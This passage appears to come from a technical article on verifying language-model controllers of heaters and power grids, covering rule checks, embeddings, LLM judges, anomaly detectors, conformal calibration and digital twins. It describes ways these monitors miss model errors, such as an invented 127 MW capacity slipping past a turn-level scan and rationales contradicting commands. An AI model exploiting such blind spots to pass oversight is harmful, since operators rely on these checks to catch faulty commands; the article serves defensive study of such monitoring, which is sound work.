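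The direction rule relies on knowing the direction of each device's effect, which can depend on the weather. At 30.0 °C outside, for example, the fan would warm the enclosure by 0.4 °C in a minute. Acceptable ranges can also vary. The plausibility rules that Bahi and Masrur use for comparison include an upper limit on solar and wind output that changes with the month and the quarter-hour, so a value that passes at noon can fail at dusk.

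The effect rule calculates residuals much as the enclosure check does. The total curtailment stated in the rationale should equal the sum, over all zones, of the curtailed fraction times the available power. If that sum is 2.0 MW and the stated total is 3.0 MW, the residual is 1.0 MW. The tolerance is 10% of the average renewable capacity per zone, or about 0.76 MW on this feeder, so the statement fails. For voltages, the program uses a table, calculated once, of how much each bus voltage changes when power at any bus changes, instead of running a full simulation at every step.

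Their system flagged all 18 false curtailment statements that the dispatcher made on its own, although for this it weighed the residuals with a trained model instead of applying a fixed threshold. As with the load forecasts, the rate depends on the tolerance: 0.36% of steps at the chosen value, 1.32% at half that value and none at double. Engineers can choose tolerances less arbitrarily by measuring the spread of the residuals in a log of sound steps. Bahi and Masrur scale their physical residuals this way, using the median deviation so that a few extreme values have little influence.

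### Why the rules should run as code

Another option is to put the rules in a prompt and ask a language model to apply them. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2025) did this with snapshots of 255 measurements from a simulated power grid. In the abnormal snapshots, three measurements were off by 15%. The rule was to flag a snapshot if any measurement lay at least three standard deviations from its normal average.

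In the easiest version of the task, the prompt gave GPT-OSS-20B only the distances, already expressed in standard deviations, and the model had to check whether any was 3 or more. Without worked examples, it classified 71.8% of the snapshots correctly, while the same rule run as code reached 88.8%. With raw measurements in the prompt, the model's accuracy was 36.2%. When given the distances, the model caught nearly every abnormal snapshot, as did the code, but it raised more false alarms. According to the reported figures, it flagged about 56% of the normal snapshots, compared with 22% for the code. Extra training on 1,200 examples raised the model's accuracy to 84.0%, still below the code's.

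This was a single open-weight model of moderate size, and a stronger one would probably do better. It would still be slower than a comparison in code, and at best equally accurate.

### What the rules cannot settle

The program can't calculate a difference when the wording is vague. "The fan should help a little" contains no number, and "keep the plant comfortable" contains neither a number nor a direction. Required fields make the model state both, but they don't constrain the prose. A model can fill in "fall" and −0.8 correctly and then write that the enclosure needs warming. The rules would pass that answer, and the operator would read a false explanation.

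Devices that act together are difficult for a different reason: the total effect can have the right sign while one device works against another, as with h = 0.8 and f = 1. The designer could ask for the intended state of each device and compare "heater off" directly with h = 0.8. The two contributions add up in the enclosure's formula, but when one device changes the effect of another, as with a valve and a pump on the same pipe, there may be no separate effect to attribute to each.

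A command can also have the right direction and a correctly predicted effect but be the wrong size. At 21.8 °C, the model might return h = 1 with the fan off and correctly predict a rise of 0.5 °C. The command passes every rule, but the enclosure reaches 22.3 °C, when h = 0.4 would have brought it exactly to the setpoint. A program could calculate 0.4 and compare, but that program would itself be a controller, leaving little reason to ask the language model for a heater level.

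### Reading free text

To check the prose itself, software must first convert it into a form that can be compared with the numbers. There are four common ways to do this, and each adds its own errors.

**Fixed patterns** search for particular strings, such as "heater off" or a number followed by "°C". They are fast and easy to inspect, but they ignore context, so "heater off" also matches "do not turn the heater off". In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program sorted verdicts by looking for the word CORRECT before it looked for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT and reported 100% accuracy for a small model. The researchers noticed the error only because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves.

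Patterns can also reject valid text. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found 4,250 cases that a strict parser scored as correct when a quantity was written in its usual form but incorrect when it was written in scientific notation. An audit showed that most of these apparent failures were recoverable, so a strict parser can make a model look less consistent than it is.

A **sentence embedding** is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model calculates from a sentence so that similar sentences get similar vectors. Software usually compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A designer might accept a rationale if its similarity to a sentence describing the true state exceeds a threshold. This test can miss contradictions because embeddings mostly capture the topic, and a contradictory rationale has the same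 topic as a sound one.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions about finance. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a model should place the vector of "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than the vector of the same sentence with 5%. The models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With numbers to one decimal place, the usual format for a temperature, the average was 51.5%. The models did much better on "above" than on "below", and generally did better when sentences were shorter and had less context around the number. The questions were synthetic and not about control, but a program that uses embeddings to compare 20.0 °C with 26.0 °C depends on the same ability.

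*RAGShield* (2026) offers an explanation. Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens. If a number takes up t of n tokens, and changing the number moves each of those tokens' vectors by at most B, then the average moves by at most (t/n)B. Changing three tokens in a text of 60 can therefore move the average by at most a twentieth of B, however large the change in the number. This holds only if the vectors of the other tokens stay the same, and in most current models they depend on neighbouring tokens. The measurements still agree with the argument. Changing a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left a similarity of 0.99983 between the two embeddings, and a change of $50,000 had no more effect than a change of $1.

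Negation is another weakness of embedding similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Words with opposite meanings also tend to have similar vectors, a long-known effect that *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) builds on. "Raise the temperature" and "lower the temperature" may therefore have very similar vectors. Extra training can reduce the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains embedding models on synthetic examples of negation and hedging.

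*A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026), in seminar proceedings published by Purdue University, uses the embedding model BGE-M3 to compare observations of computer-controlled cutting machines with a language model's recommendations. The method compares each sentence with reference descriptions of machine conditions and with "polarity anchors", apparently sentences that represent opposite judgements. It then labels the sentence Consistent, Contradiction or Borderline. Anchors are a sensible idea because the shared topic matters less when the software checks which of two opposite sentences is closer, but they don't help detect a wrong number.

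The researchers conclude that the method can reveal inconsistencies that people might overlook, and they recommend using it alongside other checks. They built the test sentences themselves, in fixed categories, so the study is evidence that the method can separate clear examples. It does not show how often the method would catch a model's own errors or wrongly flag sound advice.

In question answering, how well cosine similarity detects hallucinations depends heavily on the type of error. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), it separated hallucinated from correct answers with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the hallucinated answers in that test differed widely from the correct ones. On the test set of *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), it scored only 0.41. A rationale with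 one wrong temperature differs from a sound one by a few characters, so the 0.941 result is unlikely to hold for such errors.

**Entailment models** are trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer to what a consistency check needs than topic similarity is. However, on the questions where cosine similarity reached 0.941, a small entailment model scored 0.748. For a controller, it would make sense to have code handle the numbers instead of the entailment model. The code can calculate that h = 0.8 and f = 0 produce a rise of 0.4 °C and write "The temperature will rise", which the model can then compare with the rationale.

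**A second language model as judge** can handle vague or unusual wording best, but it tends to err by accepting what it should reject. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of other models' answers. For the best three, about 60 to 65% of mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct. When the judge checks commands to a heater, this kind of mistake lets a contradictory command through.

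Judges work better when they answer narrow questions. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge that assessed whole mathematical solutions agreed poorly with human graders on 80 examples. Separate judges for the final answer and for four kinds of faulty step did much better, with an overall F1 score of 0.93 (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is best). A judge for the enclosure should get a question such as "Does this text promise a fall in temperature?", and code should compare the answer with d.

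Adding judges gives less protection than their number suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases that a specialised grading model had got wrong with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73. These cases were selected and probably harder than average, but they show that agreement between judges is weak evidence when the same text misleads all of them.

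### Grid-Mind's layers of defence

Shamseldein combines several methods in *Grid-Mind*, the agent that once gave a capacity of 127 MW for a bus that could take 3.9 MW. Its prompt forbids the model from giving specific values for parts of the grid unless they come from a simulation in the current conversation or are well-known published standards. This works only as long as the model follows instructions.

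The next layer is a fixed program that doesn't depend on the model. It looks for questions about the capacity of a particular bus, or about which bus has the most capacity, and sends them straight to a search tool. The tool simulates connecting a load in the middle of the possible range, say 250 MW in a range from 0 to 500. If the grid can handle it, the search continues in the upper half, otherwise in the lower half. After eight or nine rounds, the remaining interval is about 1 MW wide. The method assumes that a bus which fails at one load also fails at every higher one, so the tool checks for results that contradict this and switches to a coarse scan if it finds any.

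Skipping the model also saves time. In Shamseldein's small test, the average response time with DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.7 to 27.7 seconds when this layer and the last one were on. Shamseldein classes the routing as impossible to bypass, but this is true only of questions that the program recognises, and it might not recognise one worded like "How much more could we hang on bus 14?"

The last layer scans the finished reply for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". It checks 150 characters of surrounding text for a harmless explanation, such as a reference to a published standard. If it finds an unexplained number and no analytical tool ran during that turn, the reply still goes out, but with a warning that advises the user to request a simulation.

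This scan checks whole turns and does not trace individual numbers. Suppose the agent runs a simulation for bus 14, correctly reports 3.9 MW, and adds an invented claim that bus 15 could take 127 MW. The claim passes without a warning because a tool ran during the turn. Shamseldein acknowledges this limit and suggests tracing each number to the tool call that produced it, for instance with embeddings. Embeddings distinguish numbers poorly, so it would be safer to store every tool result with its bus, quantity and unit and compare the values directly, as the reading rule does with the sensor log.

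### Reporting only numbers from a trusted solver

Rojas and colleagues propose a solver-based design for power grids that follows a stricter rule. The system may report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passes explicit verification. To verify a reply, the system calculates a residual for each condition and compares it with a tolerance. Some conditions concern physics, such as a voltage limit or the balance between power supplied and used. Others concern faithfulness, meaning that every number in the reply must match the tool's output. If any condition fails, the system reports the failure without inventing a value or quietly correcting it.

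In one of their examples, they asked GPT-4o for the total power drawn by three electrical loads. It correctly gave 900 W of active power, which does useful work, and 913.2 VA of apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. But it gave 100 var of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. The three quantities are related like the sides of a right triangle, so the reactive power had to be √(913.2² − 900²) = 154.7 var. A single line of code would have found the error from the model's own figures, without a solver.

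The rule requires a suitable tool, and "trusted" only means that the tool's assumptions are explicit and that engineers can check its results. No solver is available to check a wind forecast made by a language model, so Rojas and colleagues would check its format, range and agreement with past data, and report it with its uncertainty instead of presenting it as verified. The enclosure's formula is trusted in this limited sense, but it ignores heat loss through the walls, so on a cold day a sound prediction could differ from the formula's result by more than 0.2 °C.

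If the rule were applied strictly to the enclosure, the language model would also stop choosing the heater level. It would decide that the enclosure should cool, and a conventional program would calculate h and f. The program would also supply the expected change, which removes one source of false numbers. But a wrong prediction from the model is sometimes the only sign that it has misunderstood the situation, as with the answer that predicted a change of −0.8 °C while leaving the heater on. A designer who lets the model choose commands therefore has a reason to keep asking for its prediction and to use it only for the check.

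## Anomaly detectors trained on sensor data and actions together

The hand-written rules let the language model switch on full heat at 21.8 °C, just below the setpoint, because the direction was right and the predicted effect was accurate. Only the amount of heat was wrong, and the rules didn't define a normal amount to compare it with. An anomaly detector is a small model fitted to normal examples that gives unusual inputs a high score. It estimates how much heat is normal at 21.8 °C from a log of earlier steps, so an engineer doesn't have to specify it.

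The training log should contain only correct actions. If it comes from the language model controller, it may include errors that nobody noticed, and the detector will treat them as normal. A log from a conventional controller on the same equipment has fewer such errors, but a detector trained on it may also flag good actions by a language model that controls the equipment differently.

### What goes into the detector

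The next example needs an enclosure that loses heat through its walls, unlike the one used so far. It has the same heater but no fan. Each minute, the heat loss lowers the temperature by a sixteenth of the difference between inside and outside, so the total change is 0.5h − (T − 18)/16 degrees. At the setpoint of 22.0 °C, the loss is 0.25 °C a minute, and the heater has to run at 0.5 to hold the temperature.

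Suppose the thermometer reads 26.0 °C and the last heater level was 0.3. The model writes, "The enclosure is 4.0 °C too warm, so the heater goes to a low level", predicts a fall of 0.2 °C and returns h = 0.8. This contradicts the rationale, because 0.8 is a high level. The answer still passes every hand-written rule, because the temperature will change by 0.5 × 0.8 − 8/16 = −0.1 °C, which is a fall and is within 0.2 °C of the prediction, and the heater level has risen by less than 0.6.

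A detector receives each step as a list of numbers, the feature vector:

| Group | Features | Values in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and target | Inside temperature, outside temperature, setpoint | 26.0, 18.0, 22.0 |
| Action | Heater level, previous heater level | 0.8, 0.3 |
| Rationale | Quoted inside temperature, direction (−1, 0 or 1), predicted change | 26.0, −1, −0.2 |
| Residuals | Quoted minus logged temperature, heater level minus the level implied by the log, predicted minus modelled change | 0, +0.7, −0.1 |

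The detector uses only the rationale's labelled fields. A designer could add an embedding of the prose, but embeddings distinguish numbers poorly, and a thousand extra values would swamp the eleven that matter.

### Normal values in an abnormal combination

In the clean log, the heater level averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. It also follows the temperature closely. A line fitted to the log gives

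ĥ = 0.5 + 0.1(setpoint − T),

and the logged levels scatter around this line with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

The command of 0.8 is unremarkable on its own. It is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and if the levels are normally distributed, 23% of them are at least that far from it. Any threshold on the heater level alone that caught this command would also stop a large share of the sound ones. But at 26.0 °C, the line gives 0.5 + 0.1 × (−4.0) = 0.1. The command is 0.7 higher, which is 0.7/0.05 = 14 standard deviations.

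Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CAD*, call such a case a contextual anomaly, meaning behaviour that is unlikely given its context, though not rare overall. In their example, a plant records its operating mode along with a pressure and a temperature. Each reading can be typical for that mode even when the two are unusual together.

The law of total variance shows how much the context helps. It splits the variance of the action Y into an average variance within each context C and a variance between contexts:

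Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C]).

For the heater, this is 0.0625 = 0.0025 + 0.0600. Temperature accounts for 96% of the variance, so a detector that takes it into account only has to tolerate the remaining 4%. King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, use this argument to recommend learning the distribution of the action given the context, P(Y | C), instead of the joint distribution of action and context. On eight benchmark datasets, their method did better than detectors that don't treat context separately, but none of the datasets involved language models controlling equipment. They chose the context automatically, using a small validation set. The choice is easier in a control step, because the prompt is the context and the answer is the action.

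King and colleagues also argue that a detector trained on the joint distribution must allow for both terms of the variance. Whether it must depends on the detector, as the simplest one shows.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector x lies from the average μ of the log, in units that account for how the features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

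Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average.

For the enclosure, the two features are the heater level and the gap between setpoint and temperature. From the figures above, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.45 °C, so a gap of −4.0 °C lies 1.63 deviations from its average of zero. The command of 0.8 therefore has D² = 1.63² + 14² = 198.7, or D = 14.1, while a sound command of 0.12 at the same temperature has a distance of 1.7. If the software ignored the covariance between the features, the command of 0.8 would get a distance of only 2.0.

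A joint detector can therefore find the contradiction, as long as it models the relation between the features. It differs from a conditional detector in the first term, 1.63², which grows when the temperature is unusual, even if the command is right. Whether this is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. A sound command in a rare situation is not a hallucinated action, but the log contains little evidence about which commands are sound in such situations.

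The covariance matrix describes only linear relations. At 30.0 °C, the fitted line gives a heater level of −0.3, which is impossible. The correct command is 0, but it lies six standard deviations from the line, and its total distance is 6.8. The distance can also miss errors when the log has two separate clusters, such as a day mode and a night mode. The average then lies between the clusters, so a step halfway between them gets the lowest distance even though the equipment never runs that way.

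The features can include at most two of the quoted temperature, the logged temperature and their difference. Any two determine the third exactly, so Σ has no inverse if all three are included. Σ also has no inverse if one of the features is a setpoint that never changes in the log.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest relies on unusual points being easy to separate from the rest, and uses no average or covariance. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) describes the procedure: the program draws a random sample of the log, picks one feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part, forming a tree, until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Then it builds many more trees from new samples.

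To score a step, the program passes it through all the trees and counts the cuts before it reaches the end of a branch. If ℓ is this number and E(ℓ) its average over the trees, the score is

s = 2^(−E(ℓ)/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

where n is the number of points per tree and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The value c(n) is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a random binary tree, which puts trees of different sizes on one scale. For n = 256 it is about 10.2. A step that ends up alone after five cuts on average scores 0.71, and one that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.50.

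Each cut uses a single feature, which makes contextual anomalies harder to detect. Hariri and colleagues fitted a forest to two clusters centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest also gave low anomaly scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. They call these areas "ghost" clusters. Vertical cuts through one cluster cross horizontal cuts through the other there, so these empty areas get as many cuts as a populated region.

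A heater log can easily have this shape, with high heat on cold mornings and low heat on warm afternoons. High heat in a warm enclosure, the contradiction the detector is supposed to find, then falls into one of the ghost corners. The extended version of the forest cuts in random directions instead of along one feature at a time. Hariri and colleagues found that this removed the artefact without appreciably increasing computing time. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) also recommends slanted cuts for data whose features depend on each other.

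Irrelevant features weaken the forest too. With the eleven features in the table, only one cut in eleven falls on the residual of the heater level. The forest also can't measure how far a value lies outside the range of its log, because all the cuts lie inside that range. A heater level of 80 instead of 0.8 gets the same score as a level just above the highest one in the log. The range rule catches this error, which is a good reason to run the hand-written rules first.

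### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. If the features depend on each other, a few numbers are enough to restore a normal step, and training on clean steps teaches the network how. A step with n features x_j and reconstructed values x̂_j gets the average squared error as its score:

s = (1/n) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)².

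Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses the enclosure's gap and heater level, each divided by its standard deviation, into one number. It can represent only the line on which normal pairs lie. It therefore reconstructs a gap of 26.0 °C and a heater level of 0.8 as roughly 22.5 °C and 0.45, a different pair that is normal. The score is 2.0, about 200 times the average for clean steps.

The same line is also a weakness, because a linear autoencoder perfectly restores any point on it, however far the point lies from the training data, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. In the enclosure, 12.0 °C with a heater level of 1.52 would get an error of zero, although the heater cannot go above 1. The older method would probably flag that pair, because its Mahalanobis distance is 4.1.

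Nonlinear networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then constructed an image that resembled none of them. The network restored this image with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-restored training image. In other experiments, networks restored points between two clusters too well. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, so good results in one training run are weak evidence about the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such failures before using the detector. With two or three features, a program can score a grid of all plausible and implausible combinations.

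Bahi and Masrur use a linear version of the same idea as one of their features. They find the main patterns that explain 99.9% of the variance in clean messages from the feeder, then keep the part of each new message that these patterns cannot reproduce. This works because the loads at different buses follow a few shared daily profiles. A complete message replayed from an hour ago also fits those profiles, so the part left over is close to zero.

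### Why residuals make better features

Every detector so far had to learn from raw values that the heater level should fall as the temperature rises. If the engineer supplies the residual h − ĥ as a feature, the contradiction appears as +0.7 in a column whose normal spread is 0.05. Even an ordinary isolation forest can separate it with one cut along that column. The software must divide the residual by its own spread, which gives 14 deviations. Dividing by the spread of the heater level, 0.25, would give only 2.8.

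Residuals help most when the relation is nonlinear. In the enclosure with the fan, the fan's effect is −0.1(T − T_out)f, a product of two features. The fan cools the enclosure when the outside air is cooler and warms it when the outside air is warmer, so no single covariance between fan and predicted change describes both cases. The modelled change already includes this product, so the residual between the predicted and modelled change is near zero for a sound answer in any weather.

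The detector can also correct for a constant error in the formula. If the modelled change is always 0.1 °C too high, the residuals in the clean log centre on −0.1 instead of zero, and the detector measures deviations from −0.1. With a fixed tolerance around zero, this error takes up half the allowed deviation. If the error varies with the weather, the detector also needs the outside temperature.

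When Bahi and Masrur removed the residuals from their learned verifier's input, leaving only the messages and raw measurements, its detection score fell from 0.875 to 0.773, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues' language model, which judged grid measurements, also did much better when given each measurement's distance from its mean in standard deviations than when given raw values. Adding the means and standard deviations to the raw values closed only part of the gap, raising accuracy to 56.8%, and the model still had to do the subtraction and division itself.

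The influence of extreme residuals should be limited, because a mistake in units can produce a value thousands of times the normal spread and make everything else in the vector negligible. Bahi and Masrur compress each scaled residual with a logarithm that keeps its sign. *Flow-CAD* caps each feature's share at ten times its typical deviation and sums the shares, so an engineer can see which features caused an alarm. Capping makes sense when several moderate deviations should outweigh one extreme value. But for a heater, one residual of 14 deviations is reason enough to reject the command, so it's safer to test the largest residual separately as well.

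### From a score to a decision

A threshold on the anomaly score determines which commands are stopped. The engineer could set it at the 99th percentile of the scores of clean steps. These steps must be held out from fitting, because the detector tends to score its own training examples too low. At one command a minute, even a 1% false-alarm rate stops about 14 sound commands a day.

A conformal p-value does the same job for any detector, whatever the distribution of its scores. The software stores the scores of n clean calibration steps. A new step with score s gets

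p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

Suppose three of 199 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Then p = (1 + 3)/(199 + 1) = 0.02, so the software flags the step if the allowed false-alarm rate is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

The formula assumes that if the new step is sound and arose under the same conditions as the calibration steps, every order of the 200 scores is equally likely. This assumption is called exchangeability. It makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 200 places, so the chance that it ranks among the top four is 4/200. The smallest possible p-value with 199 calibration scores is 1/200, or 0.005, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration steps.

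The guarantee covers false alarms and nothing else. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and catch almost no errors.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). An operator has just one set. With 199 scores and a target of 5%, the long-run false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 8%, depending on the set. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but a detector that uses them can catch fewer anomalies.

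### When the calibration no longer applies

Suppose the log of the leaky enclosure comes from weeks when the outside air stayed close to 18.0 °C, and the detector uses only the inside temperature and the heater level. It flags residuals beyond 1.96 standard deviations, which gives 5% false alarms if the residuals are normally distributed. When the outside air drops to 17.2 °C, the walls lose more heat, and a sound controller needs a heater level of 0.6 instead of 0.5 to hold 22.0 °C. Sound commands are now 0.1, or two standard deviations, above what the detector predicts. The detector therefore flags 52% of sound commands, and it flags 98% if the outside air falls to 16.4 °C.

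Updating the language model can have the same effect even if the weather doesn't change. Suppose the new version corrects more gently and returns 0.3 at 26.0 °C, where the log implies 0.1. The enclosure still cools by 0.35 °C a minute, which is sound, but the residual is four deviations. A new version may also make errors that the old features do not reveal, and these would not show up in the p-values.

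For the change of season, *ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions of the p-value for covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the output stays the same. These methods give more weight to calibration steps that resemble the new conditions. They need some cold days in the log and outside temperature among the features. A model update changes the relation itself, so the engineer has to collect new clean steps and recalibrate.

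A log can also be too uniform, because neighbouring minutes resemble each other and 199 consecutive steps cover little more than three hours of one day. Bahi and Masrur avoided this by dividing a simulated year into 13 blocks of 28 days. In each block they used 16 days for training, three for calibration, three for validation and four for testing, with gaps in between, so every set covered all the seasons. On test steps without planted errors, the false-alarm rate was 5.07%, against a target of 5%.

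That figure comes from conditions designed to resemble the calibration days, and it depends on calibrating each kind of claim separately. When the researchers pooled all the calibration scores, the overall rate was still 5.00%, but it ranged from 0.6% for one kind of claim to 26.0% for another.

### An isolation forest at a water plant

Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, tested an isolation forest on recorded data from a water-treatment test plant. The forest examined 15-second windows of sensor and actuator values for signs of cyberattacks. It detected one of the four attacks, in which sensor values froze, and missed a false level reading, a forced valve and a slow drift. It also flagged 273 benign windows. The researchers report this as about 19.5%, which is the share of all 1,400 positions in the test, including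 the 200 taken up by attacks. As a share of benign positions alone, it is about 23%.

This isolation forest monitored a plant that no language model controlled, so the 19.5% is not a false-alarm rate for LLM controllers. The researchers used the forest only as a baseline for their own detector, whose rules they had tuned to this plant. They trained the forest on "the first 1,000 indices of benign data". If these are the first 1,000 positions of the same recording, they contain three of the four attacks.

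Still, the result is a useful warning about raw process data. The false alarms clustered where sensor values changed briefly during normal operation, which is when an LLM controller has to act. In an enclosure that needs one command a minute, a 23% rate would mean rejecting about 330 sound commands a day. The false-alarm rate does not depend on the algorithm alone, though. With conformal calibration, the isolation forest that Bahi and Masrur fitted to messages and measurements from their feeder had a false-alarm rate of 5.0% against a target of 5%.

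### Testing many claims at once

An answer can contain several claims, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. If the software tests ten independent claims with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it flags at least one claim in about 40% of completely sound answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This is why the coded rule of Liu and colleagues, which tested 255 grid measurements at once, flagged 22% of the normal snapshots. One normally distributed measurement exceeds the limit of three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, but with 255 independent measurements, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The actual rate was lower because the measurements are strongly correlated, so they tend to exceed the limit together.

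The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of claims. With ten claims and a permitted rate of 5%, each p-value must be 0.005 or lower, and 0.005 is the lowest value possible with 199 calibration scores.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than a Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The software sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest position i at which the p-value is at most q·i/m, and flags the claims with the i lowest p-values. Suppose five claims have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, and q is 0.10. The values of q·i/m are then 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. Only the first two p-values are within their limits, so the software flags those two claims. A Bonferroni correction with the same 0.10 would flag only the first.

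Conformal p-values are not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average if the test points are independent. Other common methods fail under this dependence. For example, Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values into a single result, can have an actual error rate of 20.5% instead of the nominal 5% when there are three times as many test points as calibration points.

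The claims in one answer are usually not independent either. A misread temperature affects the quoted reading, the heater level and the predicted change together. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses a variant that tolerates any such dependence. The paper applies it to question answering, not control. It combines several measures of how much a model's sampled answers disagree and flags the case if any p-value is under its limit. The limits are lower by a factor of at least 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For five claims this is 2.28, which reduces the first two limits in the example to 0.009 and 0.018. With these lower limits, which the stronger guarantee requires, the software would flag neither claim.

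In the feeder, Bahi and Masrur apply the standard procedure to all the claims of a step, roughly 300 of them, with q = 0.1. The false discovery rate was 0.107 on steps without planted errors, close to the target, but 0.468 during planted errors, because one false value also enlarges the residuals of correct claims connected to it by physics. For the same reason, the false-alarm rate for correct claims that shared a step with a hallucinated one was 16.74% instead of 5%. When each claim was tested separately at 10%, without the procedure, the false discovery rate was 0.984. An alarm is therefore better evidence that the answer contains an error than that a particular claim is wrong. Knowing that there is an error somewhere is often enough to decide whether to send the command.

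### What "lightweight" means

For ten features, the Mahalanobis distance requires 65 numbers, made up of ten averages and 55 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. An isolation forest with 100 trees, each built from 256 points, stores at most 25,500 cuts. The smallest autoencoder Bouman and Heskes tested, with layers of two, five, one, five and two units, has 43 parameters. Bahi and Masrur's learned verifier has 156,000 parameters, compared with 830,000 for the feeder's unusually small language model and billions for a general-purpose one.

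Running time is rarely a problem. On an ordinary processor, Bahi and Masrur measured 1.7 milliseconds per step for their autoencoder, 4.0 for the learned verifier and 33.5 for the isolation forest. A single request to the language model in the simulated office took 4.1 seconds.

Obtaining the data is the larger burden. Mahalanobis distance, isolation forests and autoencoders need only clean steps, not examples of hallucinations. Bahi and Masrur set aside 208 days for training and 39 for calibration, or about 20,000 and 3,700 steps. Someone still has to confirm that the steps are clean, which is much easier in a simulation than in a plant.

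A detector that takes little computation to run can still need a lot of labelled data to train. In *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, Eliseev and Maksimova (2026) trained a conventional classifier on about 68,000 chat answers, both sound and hallucinated, using their text and the probabilities that the language model had assigned to its own tokens. The labels combined a second language model's judgement with each answer's similarity to a reference, so they contain errors. At one step a minute, the leaky enclosure would need 47 days to produce that many steps, and hardly any of them would be hallucinations if the model controls it well.

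## How the detectors compare when tested

Hand-written rules and anomaly detectors compare a command with a formula or with a log of earlier steps, which takes milliseconds. It usually takes longer to simulate what the command would do before the equipment receives it, or to give the language model the same prompt several times and compare the answers.

### Simulating a command before sending it

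A digital twin is a simulation of the equipment, updated with the latest measurements. Software simulates the proposed command on the twin and rejects the command if the predicted result breaks a limit or misses the target.

The effect rule is a simulation of this kind that covers only one minute. A longer simulation can reveal errors that don't show in the first minute. In the leaky enclosure at 26.0 °C, a heater level of 0.8 lowers the temperature by 0.1 °C in the first minute, which looks like slow but correct cooling. At 24.4 °C, the heater supplies as much heat as the walls lose, because 0.5 × 0.8 = (24.4 − 18)/16. A one-hour simulation therefore shows the temperature levelling off 2.4 degrees above the setpoint. This prediction assumes that the heater stays at 0.8 for the whole hour, but the model controlling the enclosure chooses a new level every minute. Long simulations are therefore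 more useful for commands that stay in force, such as a setpoint or a plan with a fixed duration.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use a digital twin to recover from faults in two simulated processes, a mixing unit and a stirred chemical reactor. Language-model agents propose a recovery plan, and the software tests it in the twin against operating limits, the process dynamics and interlocks, which are automatic locks that block dangerous actions. The agents revise any plan that is rejected. If they find no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety fallback takes control.

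Simulation can take up much of the decision time. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for controlling chemical processes during faults, a digital twin simulated the effects of each proposed action 30 minutes ahead. In a test campaign with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes of decision time. The model used about 2.8 million tokens over 20 scenarios with validation, compared with 0.9 million without it.

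In one version of the test, the twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions. Because the criterion was full recovery, the twin also rejected proposals that would have improved the situation without restoring every target, so the other 97% should not all be counted as hallucinations.

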